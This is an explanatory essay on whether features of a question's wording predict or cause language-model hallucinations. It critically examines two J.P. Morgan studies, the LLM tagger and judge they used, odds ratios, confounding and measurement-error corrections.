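# Do features of a question's wording predict wrong answers from language models, and do they cause them?

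## What is a hallucination, and why might the wording of a question matter?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and answer a question by writing a likely continuation of it. The answer is nearly always fluent but not always true. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination if it is false or unsupported by the material the model should have relied on.

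In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Language models give false answers to some questions much more often than to others. The subject explains part of the difference, since a model that gets an obscure birthday wrong will usually get the capital of France right. Phrasing might also matter, because questions that are vague, contain a "not", or have clauses nested inside other clauses could be harder to answer correctly. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for such patterns in 369,837 questions, and Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, trained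 a system that rewords questions before a model answers them. Both papers come from J.P. Morgan's AI research group.

### False statements, wrong marks and refusals

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on automatic summaries, it came to cover any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. Many current papers use it to mean that an answer is factually wrong.

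The same answer can be a hallucination under one of these meanings but not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies general knowledge questions would call it correct.

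*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark from Yejin Bang and colleagues, uses "factuality" to mean correctness against an established source of knowledge and "hallucination" to mean disagreement with the text the model had in training or in the prompt. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, with so many definitions in use, differences between scores on two benchmarks partly reflect how each benchmark defines hallucination.

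The two J.P. Morgan studies compare each response with a reference answer and count it as a hallucination if it scores badly. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of thousands of answers, but it can mark a true answer wrong if the answer fits a different reading of the question. It can also mark a lucky guess right, and the grader, which in these studies is itself a language model, can make mistakes.

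Most tests also count a reply of "I don't know" as a failure, although it is not a false statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. A test that counts refusals as failures would record failure rates of 78% and 76%, and would rank o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. The judge in the J.P. Morgan studies also returns only a yes or a no, and because it compares replies with a reference answer, it will usually mark a refusal as wrong.

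### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model produces a birthday when it could decline to answer. One part of their explanation is about training and the other is about tests.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns in that text, and models rarely get either wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the text, it can't be inferred from the rest, and all 365 dates look about equally plausible.

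The paper formalizes this as a theorem by relating generation to a simpler task, sorting valid statements from erroneous ones. Any language model can do this crudely, because it assigns each statement a probability, and statements above some threshold can be accepted and the rest rejected. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its rate of missorting statements, apart from small correction terms. So when a model has no way to tell valid statements from erroneous ones, as with birthdays that weren't in its training text, it must also generate errors. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

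The same authors put a number on it in a stylised setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Country capitals turn up again and again in the text, and models seldom miss them. (A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would escape the theorem, but it would also be a very poor predictor of text.)

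Later stages of training could in principle teach a model to decline. The second part of the explanation is that tests discourage it. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, which beats zero. Suppose instead that each wrong answer costs $L$ points and a refusal still scores zero. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

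$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3 points, guessing pays only above 75% confidence. With no penalty it always pays.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The published scores imply that wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from about 28% to about 9% of questions. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

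This account explains why a model that lacks a fact tends to supply one anyway, however the question is phrased. If wording matters, it must be because certain wordings lead the model to answer a different question from the one the person meant, make a fact it learned harder to retrieve, or appear mostly in questions about facts it never learned.

### Three routes from wording to a wrong answer

Watson and colleagues wrote instructions for their tagger, the language model that decides which properties each question has. The instructions label "Tell me about Tesla" as lacking specificity, because it could concern the company, its cars or its stock. They do not give that label to "Summarize Tesla's 2024 Q4 earnings call in 5 bullets", because it specifies the time, scope and format.

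When a request is unclear, a model may answer a different question from the one the person meant. Someone who types "Tell me about Tesla" may want the share price and get a history of electric cars. Every sentence of that history may be true, but a grader whose reference answer is the share price will still mark it wrong. Kalai and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases from their theory. In their example, a model takes a question about phones to mean cellphones when the person meant land lines, and they note that nobody can judge the error from the question and answer alone. Vague questions may also lead models to make false statements. Watson and colleagues suggest that an underspecified question leaves a model more room to speculate, which is plausible, but this is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

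A question can also be definite but hard to parse. One could ask for the same five bullets like this: "Of the call on which Tesla, whose 2024 had by then ended, discussed the quarter that closed it, give a summary, which should have 5 bullets." The request is the same, but a reader has to work harder to understand it, and a model might lose track of which phrase belongs to which. Phrasing that is unusual but easy to parse could also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues list prompts that differ substantially from the training text as one source of error, and give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models may get wrong.

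The topic of a question also matters. If the request named a small mining company whose earnings calls almost nobody writes about, instead of Tesla, it would be just as clear and easy to parse, but the model would be far more likely to invent the bullets. Cho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models do worse on less popular subjects. Questions on such subjects also tend to contain technical terms and unfamiliar names. A researcher who counted wrong answers would therefore find that technical terms are associated with errors, even if the terms didn't cause them. Replacing those terms with everyday words would not give the model the facts it lacks.

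A question's wording causes a wrong answer only when the request is unclear or the sentence is tangled. When the topic causes the error instead, the wording is only associated with that topic.

The Tesla pair shows how easily these get mixed up. Going by clarity alone, the earnings-call question should be the safer one. But the model that Watson and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024, before the fourth quarter of that year had begun. Without a transcript or a web search, that model could only decline the precise question or make something up. It could have met "Tell me about Tesla" with a handful of facts that appear in thousands of documents. (Neither question was part of the test itself; they served only as examples for the tagger.)

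### Features, odds and weights

To study this at scale, researchers first turn each question into a list of features. A feature is a property they record as present or absent, such as "contains negation", or as a number, such as length. "Tell me about Tesla", unlike the earnings-call question, has the feature "lack of specificity".

Researchers usually use odds to measure how strongly a feature is associated with wrong answers. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance of a wrong answer is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is how many times larger the odds of a worse outcome are when a feature is present than when it is absent. If vague questions had an odds ratio of 2, and the odds of a wrong answer were 0.25 for other questions, the odds for vague questions would be 0.5. That is a chance of about 33%, which is less than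 double the original 20%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 means that the feature is associated with better outcomes.

Since a question has many features at once, researchers fit a statistical model to all of them together. In its simplest form the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a wrong answer, each $x$ is a feature (1 if present and 0 if absent), and $a$ sets the predicted chance when every feature is absent. Each $w$ is a weight, also called a coefficient. Fitting means adjusting $a$ and the weights until the predicted chances match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. A positive weight raises the predicted chance of a wrong answer and a negative weight lowers it. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of a weight gives the odds ratio, so a weight of 0.69 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.

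A weight reflects a comparison between questions that are alike in the other features on the list. It cannot account for anything the list leaves out. The most important omission is a confounder, which influences both the feature and the outcome and so links them even if neither causes the other. An obscure topic is a likely confounder because it brings technical terms into the question and errors into the answer. Confounders can also hide a real effect. If people who ask about difficult financial details also tend to write precise questions, precision might look useless or even harmful in the data even though it helped everyone who used it.

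The direct way to deal with a confounder is to intervene, which means deliberately changing one thing to see what follows. Comparing a model's responses to the two Tesla questions would not isolate the effect of wording, because the questions have different correct answers. Suppose instead that the person wanted the earnings call from the start. Adding the date and the format to "Tell me about Tesla" then changes the wording but not the answer they want, and repeating this over many questions would show whether the added detail helps. Even this edit changes more than one feature, because it makes the question longer and adds a date. Some features cannot be edited cleanly at all. Watson and colleagues say this about answerability, which is whether a question has a checkable answer, because nobody can change it without changing what the question means.

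### Predicting an answer and changing it

A feature of a question's wording can predict wrong answers without causing them. Technical vocabulary, for example, could be an excellent guide to which questions a model will get wrong, even if replacing it would not improve the answers. A bank that wants to send risky questions to a human expert could use such a feature without knowing why it works, but a program that rewrites questions helps only if changing the feature changes the answer.

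Watson and colleagues warn readers not to take their correlations as evidence of causality, but they also advise people to add a time, a place or a named entity to vague questions. This advice concerns the effect of changing a question, but it rests on comparisons between different questions that already varied in vagueness.

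## How are questions and answers turned into data?

Watson and colleagues took their questions from benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers that researchers use to test language models. One question is "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?", and the right answer is 2010. Instead of this sentence, the statistical model receives 17 yes/no tags, four numbers, the dataset, the task format and a label for how often the language model got the question wrong.

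The 13 benchmarks range from TruthfulQA, with 807 questions built around common misconceptions, to TriviaQA, with about 88,000 trivia questions. The Beyoncé question comes from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Researchers can give the model such a question with its passage, so that the model only has to find the answer (the extractive format), or without the passage, so that the model has to know the answer (abstractive). Other questions come with a list of options (multiple choice). Three of the benchmarks appear in two formats each, which makes 16 configurations. Together they contain 85,892 extractive questions, 81,697 multiple-choice questions and 202,248 abstractive ones.

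Most of these questions are test questions with short, checkable answers, and they look little like what people type into a chatbot, though Watson and colleagues call them "real-world queries". A question in this collection may be vague only because it appears without its passage. For example, only someone who had read the passage would know which terrace is meant in "What type of forested areas can be found on the highest terrace?"

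### Tags and numbers

The same August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions and tagged their features. For each feature, it was given a rubric with three criteria and five worked examples, and it returned true or false with a short reason. The rubric for negation begins "Uses explicit negation tokens (not, no, never, without, hardly, scarcely)". One criterion for lack of specificity is "Multiple plausible interpretations", and one for answerability is "Has a verifiable answer given supplied context or widely-known facts". A question needs to meet only one criterion to be tagged as lacking specificity. For most other features, it is unclear from the paper and the prompt whether a question must meet one criterion or all three.

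The shares in this table follow from the paper's counts.

| Feature | What the tagger looks for | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intention grounding | a clear purpose, such as "summarize" or "compare" | 96% |
| Answerability | an answer that someone could check | 93% |
| Presupposition | a non-trivial assumption, such as that a fraud took place | 87% |
| Domain specificity | a need for specialist knowledge | 81% |
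| Named entities | names of people, places, organisations or works, and dates | 71% |
| Contextual constraints | a time, place or condition that narrows the answer | 66% |
| Polysemous words | a key word whose meaning the context leaves open | 38% |
| Pragmatic features | a meaning beyond the literal one, as in "Can you pass the salt?" | 27% |
| Anaphora | a word such as "it" with nothing to refer back to | 22% |
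| Lack of specificity | missing details, or several possible readings | 18% |
| Clause complexity | several subordinate clauses | 16% |
| Rare words | uncommon or highly technical terms | 11% |
| Query-scenario mismatch | a request that doesn't fit the task format | 9% |
| Superlatives | "fastest", "the most" | 8% |
| Negation | "not", "never", "without" | 4% |
| Subjectivity | a request for an opinion | 3% |
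| Excessive details | details that make no difference to the answer | 2% |

Ordinary software calculated the four numbers. One is the question's length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The other three come from a parser, a program that analyzes a sentence's grammar: the number of clauses, the depth of the chain in which words depend on other words, and the height of the sentence's grammatical tree.

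The abstract of the February 2026 preprint gives 17 dimensions, while the abstract Watson and colleagues published that March gives 22. The tags and numbers add up to 21. The paper also lists the task format as a feature, which would bring the total to 22, so the two versions probably describe the same data.

### Six paraphrases and one judge

GPT-4o's training data may have included popular benchmarks, so it could repeat a memorized answer to a familiar question, which would show little about how it handles the wording. Watson and colleagues therefore based the risk label on paraphrases. They had GPT-4o reword each question and kept the first six versions whose similarity to the original was at least 0.85. The Beyoncé question, for example, might become "In what year did Beyoncé step back from her music career?" The similarity score combines the outputs of two smaller models that compare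 texts by meaning.

GPT-4o then answered the six paraphrases, and each answer received a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{judge} + 0.3 \times \text{fuzzy match} + 0.1 \times \text{BLEU-1}$$

The judge is a language model that compares each answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Fuzzy match measures how similar two texts are in spelling, from 0 to 1. Cho and colleagues, who use the same formula, describe a version that compares sets of words. This version ignores word order and repetition, and it gives full marks to an answer that contains every word of the reference. BLEU-1, a measure from machine translation research, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference.

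The correct reply "Beyoncé took a break from music in 2010" should get 1 from the judge. It also gets 1 for fuzzy match, because it contains the reference "2010", but only 1/8 for BLEU-1, because its other seven words are not in the reference. Its total is about 0.91. The false reply "2011" should get 0 from the judge and gets 0 for BLEU-1, but it gets 0.75 for fuzzy match, because three of its four characters are right. Its total is about 0.23.

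An answer counts as right if it scores above 0.5. (Watson and colleagues write the opposite, that an answer above 0.5 counts as hallucinated. This is presumably a slip, because all three terms go up when an answer is correct, and Cho and colleagues use the same sum as a reward for correct answers.)

With these weights, the judge alone decides every case. If it accepts an answer, the score is at least 0.6. If it rejects one, the other two terms can add at most 0.4, so even an answer identical to the reference counts as wrong. Any weights that gave the judge more than half of the total would have the same effect. Watson and colleagues chose theirs by trying many combinations on 100 answers that people had marked. Their choice has no effect on the risk labels, but it does affect Cho and colleagues' system, which learns from the score itself.

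A question is Safe if none of its six answers is wrong, Borderline if one to three are, and Risky if four or more are. Overall, 45% of questions were Safe, 24% Borderline and 31% Risky. The share of Risky questions was 8% in the extractive format, 23% in multiple choice and 45% in the abstractive format.

### How good is the judge?

Cho and colleagues compared the combined score with human marks on 1,000 answers and found a ROC-AUC of 0.973, which means a randomly chosen right answer has a 97.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's accuracy could still be well below 97%.

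Suppose the judge is correct with probability $a$, whether the answer it is judging is right or wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it judges both correctly with probability $a^2$ and both incorrectly with probability $(1-a)^2$. Otherwise it gives the two answers the same verdict, and fuzzy match and BLEU-1 break the tie. The ROC-AUC equals $a$ if they do no better than chance, and $1-(1-a)^2$ if they always break the tie correctly. An ROC-AUC of 0.973 is therefore compatible with a judge that is correct anywhere from 84% to 97% of the time. The risk labels depend only on the judge, so the tie-breakers can't correct its mistakes in those labels.

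Cho and colleagues also had five OpenAI models judge the same 1,000 answers. On average, two judges agreed on about 90% of verdicts. Their average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was about 0.79. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini agreed most closely (0.92), while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano reached only 0.62. When two judges disagree about an answer, one of them must be wrong. But comparing judges can't reveal mistakes that all five share, and models from one company could well share some.

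Small error rates in judging add up over six answers. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of right answers, independently each time, about one in six of the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all six times will be labeled Borderline. At a 10% error rate, almost half will be. Independent errors seldom turn a Safe question into a Risky one, because that takes four of them. It is more likely when the reference answer is too narrow and the judge repeats the same mistake.

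### Original wording, paraphrased outcome

The tags describe the original question, but the label describes answers to its paraphrases. This matters most for features that depend on exact wording. One of the tagger's examples of negation is "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" A faithful paraphrase could be "Which vaccines use a technology other than mRNA?", which has no "not", although the original question is still tagged for negation.

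If a "not" raises the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 40%, and half of the paraphrases drop it, GPT-4o would get 30% of the paraphrases wrong on average, and the data would show half of the real effect. Paraphrasing can also untangle convoluted clauses, which would hide part of their effect in the same way. But an obscure topic stays obscure in every paraphrase, and a question that doesn't say which terrace it means should remain unclear after a faithful rewording. The design therefore understates the effects of form more than those of meaning and topic, so a small weight for negation is weak evidence that negation is harmless.

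### Labels that resemble older ones

There is also some doubt about which model's mistakes the labels record. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, ran a similar exercise on 369,837 questions, exactly as many as in the later study. The model they tested was GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker one. It answered each question in its original form and in five rewordings, and the researchers marked the answers by partial text matching, without a judge. Their results are nearly the same as those of the later study:

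| Wrong answers out of six | 2024 study, GPT-3.5-turbo | 2026 study, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165,471 | 164,781 |
| 1 to 3 | 88,670 | 88,573 |
| 4 to 6 | 115,696 | 115,266 |

The results are just as close within each question format. All six answers were right for 69.0% of extractive questions in both studies, 47.4% and 47.0% of multiple-choice questions, and 32.9% and 33.4% of abstractive questions.

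The resemblance is surprising because the two models differ so much in strength and their answers were marked in different ways. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues list a score of 81.4% for GPT-4o and 53.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The later study, by Watson and colleagues, may have reused most of the older labels, although they state that their labels come from GPT-4o's answers and don't comment on the resemblance. If they did reuse the labels, the weights describe GPT-3.5-turbo's mistakes under a cruder marking scheme, and the quality of the judge doesn't affect them.

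### Does the tagger get it right?

Cho and colleagues used a slightly later version of GPT-4o to tag 1,000 questions five times each. Depending on the feature, the repeated tags agreed 97.4% to 99.7% of the time. This shows that the tagger is consistent, but it could be making the same mistake each time. Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy for rare features. Only 2% of questions have excessive details, so a tagger that always returned "false" for that feature would have perfect agreement and be correct 98% of the time, yet miss every case.

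Watson and colleagues say they calibrated each rubric on 100 questions, but they do not report how often the tags were correct. A random sample of 100 would contain about four questions with negation and two with excessive details, too few to estimate how accurate those two tags are.

Some of the published example tags look wrong. The tagger marked "supervised" as polysemous in a question about who supervised a sting operation, even though its stated reason was that the context settles the meaning. Under the rubric, that should have been a "no". The prompt probably contributed to the error, because it gives "What is the weather like in Java?" as an example of ambiguity, on the grounds that Java could be a programming language. The tagger also counted "first" in "the first stage of cellular respiration" as a superlative. It is also hard to believe that 81% of a collection full of trivia needs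 specialist knowledge, since the prompt gives "Who was Ada Lovelace?" as an example of a question that does not.

The tag for clause complexity can be checked against the parser's count of clauses. If the two measured the same thing, both should be associated with more wrong answers or both with fewer. In the fitted model, the tag is associated with more wrong answers and the count with fewer, so at least one of them must reflect something other than the number of clauses.

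The tagger marked the Beyoncé question as not answerable, with the explanation that the event "may not have a definitive, verifiable answer". The SQuAD passage contains one, but the tagging prompt includes only the question, so the tagger has to rely on its own knowledge. The instructions even encourage this. Their example of an answerable question is "Who wrote The Road?", and the sample reason is that there is a single verifiable fact, "Cormac McCarthy". A model can easily recognise that this question has an answer if it knows the author, but otherwise it may conclude that there is none. GPT-4o did both the tagging and the answering, so the "answerable" tag may partly reflect whether GPT-4o knows the answer. Using GPT-3.5-turbo's answers would weaken this connection but not remove it, since the two models probably lack many of the same facts.

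### Errors that follow the answers

Watson and colleagues expect mistakes in the tags to make the weights smaller and not to change their signs. This is correct for what statisticians call classical measurement error, which is unrelated to the true value of the feature and to everything else in the analysis. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, give the textbook formula for a model with one feature:

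$$\text{estimated weight} = \text{true weight} \times \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true feature and $\sigma_\eta^2$ the variance of the error. More error means a larger denominator and a smaller weight. (With several features even this is not guaranteed. If the tagger often misses complex clauses, part of their effect may show up in the weight for some related feature instead.)

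The formula no longer applies if the tagger makes more mistakes on the questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, all with checkable answers, and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The tagger mistakenly marks as unanswerable 5% of the questions the model gets right (35) and 14% of those it gets wrong (42). Among these 77 questions, the odds of a wrong answer are 42 to 35, or 1.2. Among the other 923, they are 258 to 665, or 0.39. The odds ratio for answerability is then 0.39/1.2, or about 0.32.

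Every question in this example is answerable, so answerability has no effect, and the tagger is correct 92% of the time. The apparent protection comes entirely from the tagger's mistakes. If the same 77 mistakes had fallen evenly on both groups, the odds ratio would have been 1. Watson and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.33 for answerability. The error rates in this example are invented, so they don't prove that tagging mistakes produced that estimate, but they show that fairly modest errors would be enough if they fell unevenly on the two groups.

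A judge's errors can also bias the comparison between groups of questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a language model supplies the outcome and scores one group slightly too high and another slightly too low. Its errors average to zero over the whole sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by the full difference between its average errors for each. If a judge rejects 10% of true answers to vague questions, because the reference fits only one reading, and 2% of true answers to precise ones, vague questions will look worse than they are.

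Social scientists have run into these problems when using language models to label text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which weaken associations, from systematic ones, which push them in a particular direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that annotations shifted with context and cues of prestige, and warns that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse relationships. In simulations by Canen and Enamorado, the estimated weights were sometimes about half the true weights and sometimes well above them. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), analyses using uncorrected annotations found nonexistent effects in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with the 5% allowed by the usual standard.

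### What could correct the weights?

Canen and Enamorado propose a correction for measurement error that needs no human labels. Researchers split the data, measure the same feature separately from each part, and use one measurement to correct the other. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, whatever the measurements have in common must come from the feature itself. When Canen and Enamorado applied this to a study of gendered language in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%.

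Canen and Enamorado's method would do little to correct the question tags, because it removes only errors that vary independently from one measurement to the next. A tagger that labels questions unanswerable because it can't answer them itself will do so in every part of the data. Cho and colleagues found high agreement across repeats, which suggests that there is little independent error to remove.

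Other corrections rely on human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews two of them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In both, people label a sample of the data, and researchers use the differences between the human and machine labels to correct the results for the whole dataset. For example, the tagger labels 18% of all questions as lacking specificity. If people checked 1,000 random questions and gave that label to 12% of them, while the tagger had given it to 18%, researchers would subtract six percentage points from the overall figure. Correcting a weight takes more algebra but follows the same idea, and it works even if the tagger's mistakes depend on the outcome, provided that the human labels are right.

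In the tests reported in *Large Language Model Hacking*, design-based supervised learning considerably reduced the rate of false findings, and another correction, CDI, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels and not the language model's annotations gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones.

Watson and colleagues use no correction of this kind. For common features, a random sample of 1,000 questions would be a reasonable start, but it would contain only about 43 questions tagged with negation and 19 tagged with excessive details. For rare features like these, people would have to label extra questions that carry the tag, and the analysis would have to account for the uneven sampling.

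## Which features go with wrong answers, and how strongly?

Watson and colleagues used an ordinal logistic model to relate the tags to the risk labels. It extends the two-outcome logistic model to three ordered outcomes: Safe, Borderline and Risky.

The model first gives each question a score, the weighted sum of its features:

$$\eta = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

A higher score $\eta$ means a greater risk of wrong answers. Two cutpoints on this scale, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$, mark the boundary between Safe and Borderline and the boundary between Borderline and Risky. The score doesn't settle the label, because questions with the same features often turn out differently. It only determines how likely each label is:

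$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y \le k)}{\Pr(Y > k)} = \tau_k - \eta$$

Here $Y$ is the label (0 for Safe, 1 for Borderline, 2 for Risky) and $k$ is 0 or 1. With $k=0$, the left side is the logarithm of the odds that a question is Safe. With $k=1$, it is the logarithm of the odds that a question is Safe or Borderline. The three probabilities follow:

$$\Pr(\text{Safe}) = \sigma(\tau_0-\eta)$$
$$\Pr(\text{Borderline}) = \sigma(\tau_1-\eta) - \sigma(\tau_0-\eta)$$
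$$\Pr(\text{Risky}) = 1 - \sigma(\tau_1-\eta)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logarithm of odds back into a probability. Fitting sets the cutpoints along with the weights.

Suppose the cutpoints are 0.20 and 1.39, and a question has none of the features, so its score is 0. Its chances of being Safe, Borderline and Risky are then 55%, 25% and 20%. Lack of specificity has a weight of 0.868, so a vague but otherwise identical question would have that score, and its chances would be 34%, 29% and 37%. The odds ratio, 2.38, is a quicker way to get the chance of Risky. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of about 0.6, or a chance of about 37%.

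The model uses the same odds ratio at both cutpoints (the proportional odds assumption), so the odds of being Borderline or worse also go up by a factor of 2.38. The model also assumes that features don't interact. If a question is both vague and full of subordinate clauses, its odds of being Risky are multiplied by 2.38 × 1.76, or about 4.2, which would raise a 20% chance to 51%. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations may be worse or less bad than this.

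### The weights

The first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last follows from the odds ratios.

| Feature | Weight | Odds ratio | Rank correlation with risk | A 20% chance of Risky becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 0.868 | 2.38 | 0.271 | 37% |
| Clause complexity | 0.568 | 1.76 | 0.155 | 31% |
| Negation | 0.311 | 1.36 | 0.028 | 25% |
| Anaphora | 0.214 | 1.24 | 0.107 | 24% |
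| Rare words | 0.095 | 1.10 | 0.055 | 22% |
| Intention grounding | −0.168 | 0.85 | −0.159 | 17% |
| Answerability | −1.106 | 0.33 | −0.228 | 8% |

Several of the remaining features have odds ratios close to 1, including named entities (1.01), contextual constraints (1.05) and polysemous words (1.10).

The rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is calculated for each feature without adjusting for the others. It is also small for rare features, even if they greatly raise the risk of a wrong answer. Only 4% of the questions contain a negation, so negation can't account for many of the wrong answers. Its correlation is therefore tiny, even though its weight is the third largest among the features that raise risk.

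The correlation for intention grounding is about as strong as that for clause complexity, but its weight is small. Questions with a clear purpose also tend to be answerable (the two tags have a correlation of 0.60), so a clear purpose adds little to the prediction once answerability is accounted for. Answerability has the largest weight, but that weight is also the most doubtful, since the tagger may partly be marking questions as answerable because it can answer them.

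In their introduction, Watson and colleagues group negation with rare words and superlatives, as features that confuse people but have minimal association with a language model's errors. They later list it among the strong associations in their findings. Its odds ratio of 1.36 is between minimal and strong, and the true figure may well be higher, because the labels come from paraphrases that can lose the "not".

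### Why the p-values say little

A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one observed by chance if there were none. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With about 369,000 questions, a rank correlation of about 0.003 is enough to reach that threshold, so almost every association is statistically significant. Domain specificity, for example, has a p-value below 0.00001, but its correlation is −0.013, which is negligible for any practical purpose.

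The same is true of the weights. Of the 21 weights, 19 are significant, including the one for contextual constraints, which would raise a 20% chance of Risky to 20.7%.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent and influential" works and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The p-value was below $10^{-201}$, but Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.115. These percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.3, nearly the same as for lack of specificity, which has a far smaller p-value still. Much of the difference in p-values comes from sample size, so it would be a mistake to rank features by p-value.

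P-values also account only for chance, not for tagging mistakes or confounders. The usual calculation treats questions as independent, although many SQuAD questions are about the same passage and a model is likely to get them right or wrong together. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the published standard errors, most of which are about 0.01.

### Task format matters more than any feature

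Abstractive questions, which come without a passage or options, are labeled Risky 44.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for multiple-choice questions and 8.0% for extractive questions, which come with a passage. The odds of a Risky label are about nine times as high for abstractive questions as for extractive ones. Answerability, the strongest feature, changes the odds by only a factor of three.

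Format also affects how much a feature matters in practice. With an odds ratio of 2.38, vagueness would raise an 8.0% chance of a wrong answer to 17%, an increase of 9 percentage points, and a 44.5% chance to 66%, an increase of 21 points.

Some of the gap between formats comes from differences in the questions. TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two of the largest benchmarks, appear only in the abstractive format. But all of the extractive questions come from SQuAD, and when Watson and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each benchmark, SQuAD without its passages was among the riskiest. Removing the passage therefore seems to make wrong answers much more likely, even when the questions come from the same benchmark.

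Format also breaks the proportional odds assumption. According to the published counts, the odds of being Risky are 9.3 times as high in the abstractive format as in the extractive one, while the odds of being Borderline or worse are only 4.4 times as high. A passage therefore does more to prevent repeated failure than an occasional slip. A model with a single number for each format gives a value between the two.

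### Adjusting for dataset and format

The weights in the table come from a fit that includes only the features and does not control for dataset or format, which is a serious limitation. If vague questions are more common in the abstractive benchmarks, some of the weight for vagueness is due to the lack of a passage in those benchmarks.

Mixing datasets can make question length look like a better predictor of difficulty than it is. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared 840 hard multiple-choice questions, which most models in earlier tests had got wrong, with 8,893 others from the same ten datasets. The hard questions had a median length of 61 words, against 27 for the rest, but the two groups drew on the datasets in very different proportions. When the researchers reweighted the other questions to match the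 mix in the hard group, their median length rose to 65 words, which eliminated the difference.

Watson and colleagues deal with this problem in a second fit, which adds two terms to each question's score:

$$\eta = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + \alpha_{\text{dataset}} + \gamma_{\text{format}}$$

The term $\alpha$ is a constant for the question's dataset, and $\gamma$ is a constant for its format. These constants account for differences between datasets and between formats, so the weights now come from comparing questions within the same group.

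The paper shows the adjusted weights only in a figure. Its text says that answerability is still strongly associated with fewer wrong answers, and that lack of specificity, negation and anaphora are still associated with more. Clause complexity is also still associated with more wrong answers, but it is now in a group with smaller weights, after ranking second in the unadjusted table. HotpotQA may partly explain the change. It is one of the riskiest benchmarks, and its questions often need several clauses because they require several linked facts. Without the adjustment, the weight for clause complexity would have reflected some of HotpotQA's difficulty.

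The adjustment accounts only for differences between datasets. TriviaQA, for example, contains both easy and obscure questions, but the adjustment uses the same constant for all of them.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Watson and colleagues also refitted the model repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time. If an association came from one unusual dataset, its weight should change sharply when that dataset is left out. The signs and order of the main weights hardly changed, and answerability and lack of specificity stayed at opposite ends of the ranking.

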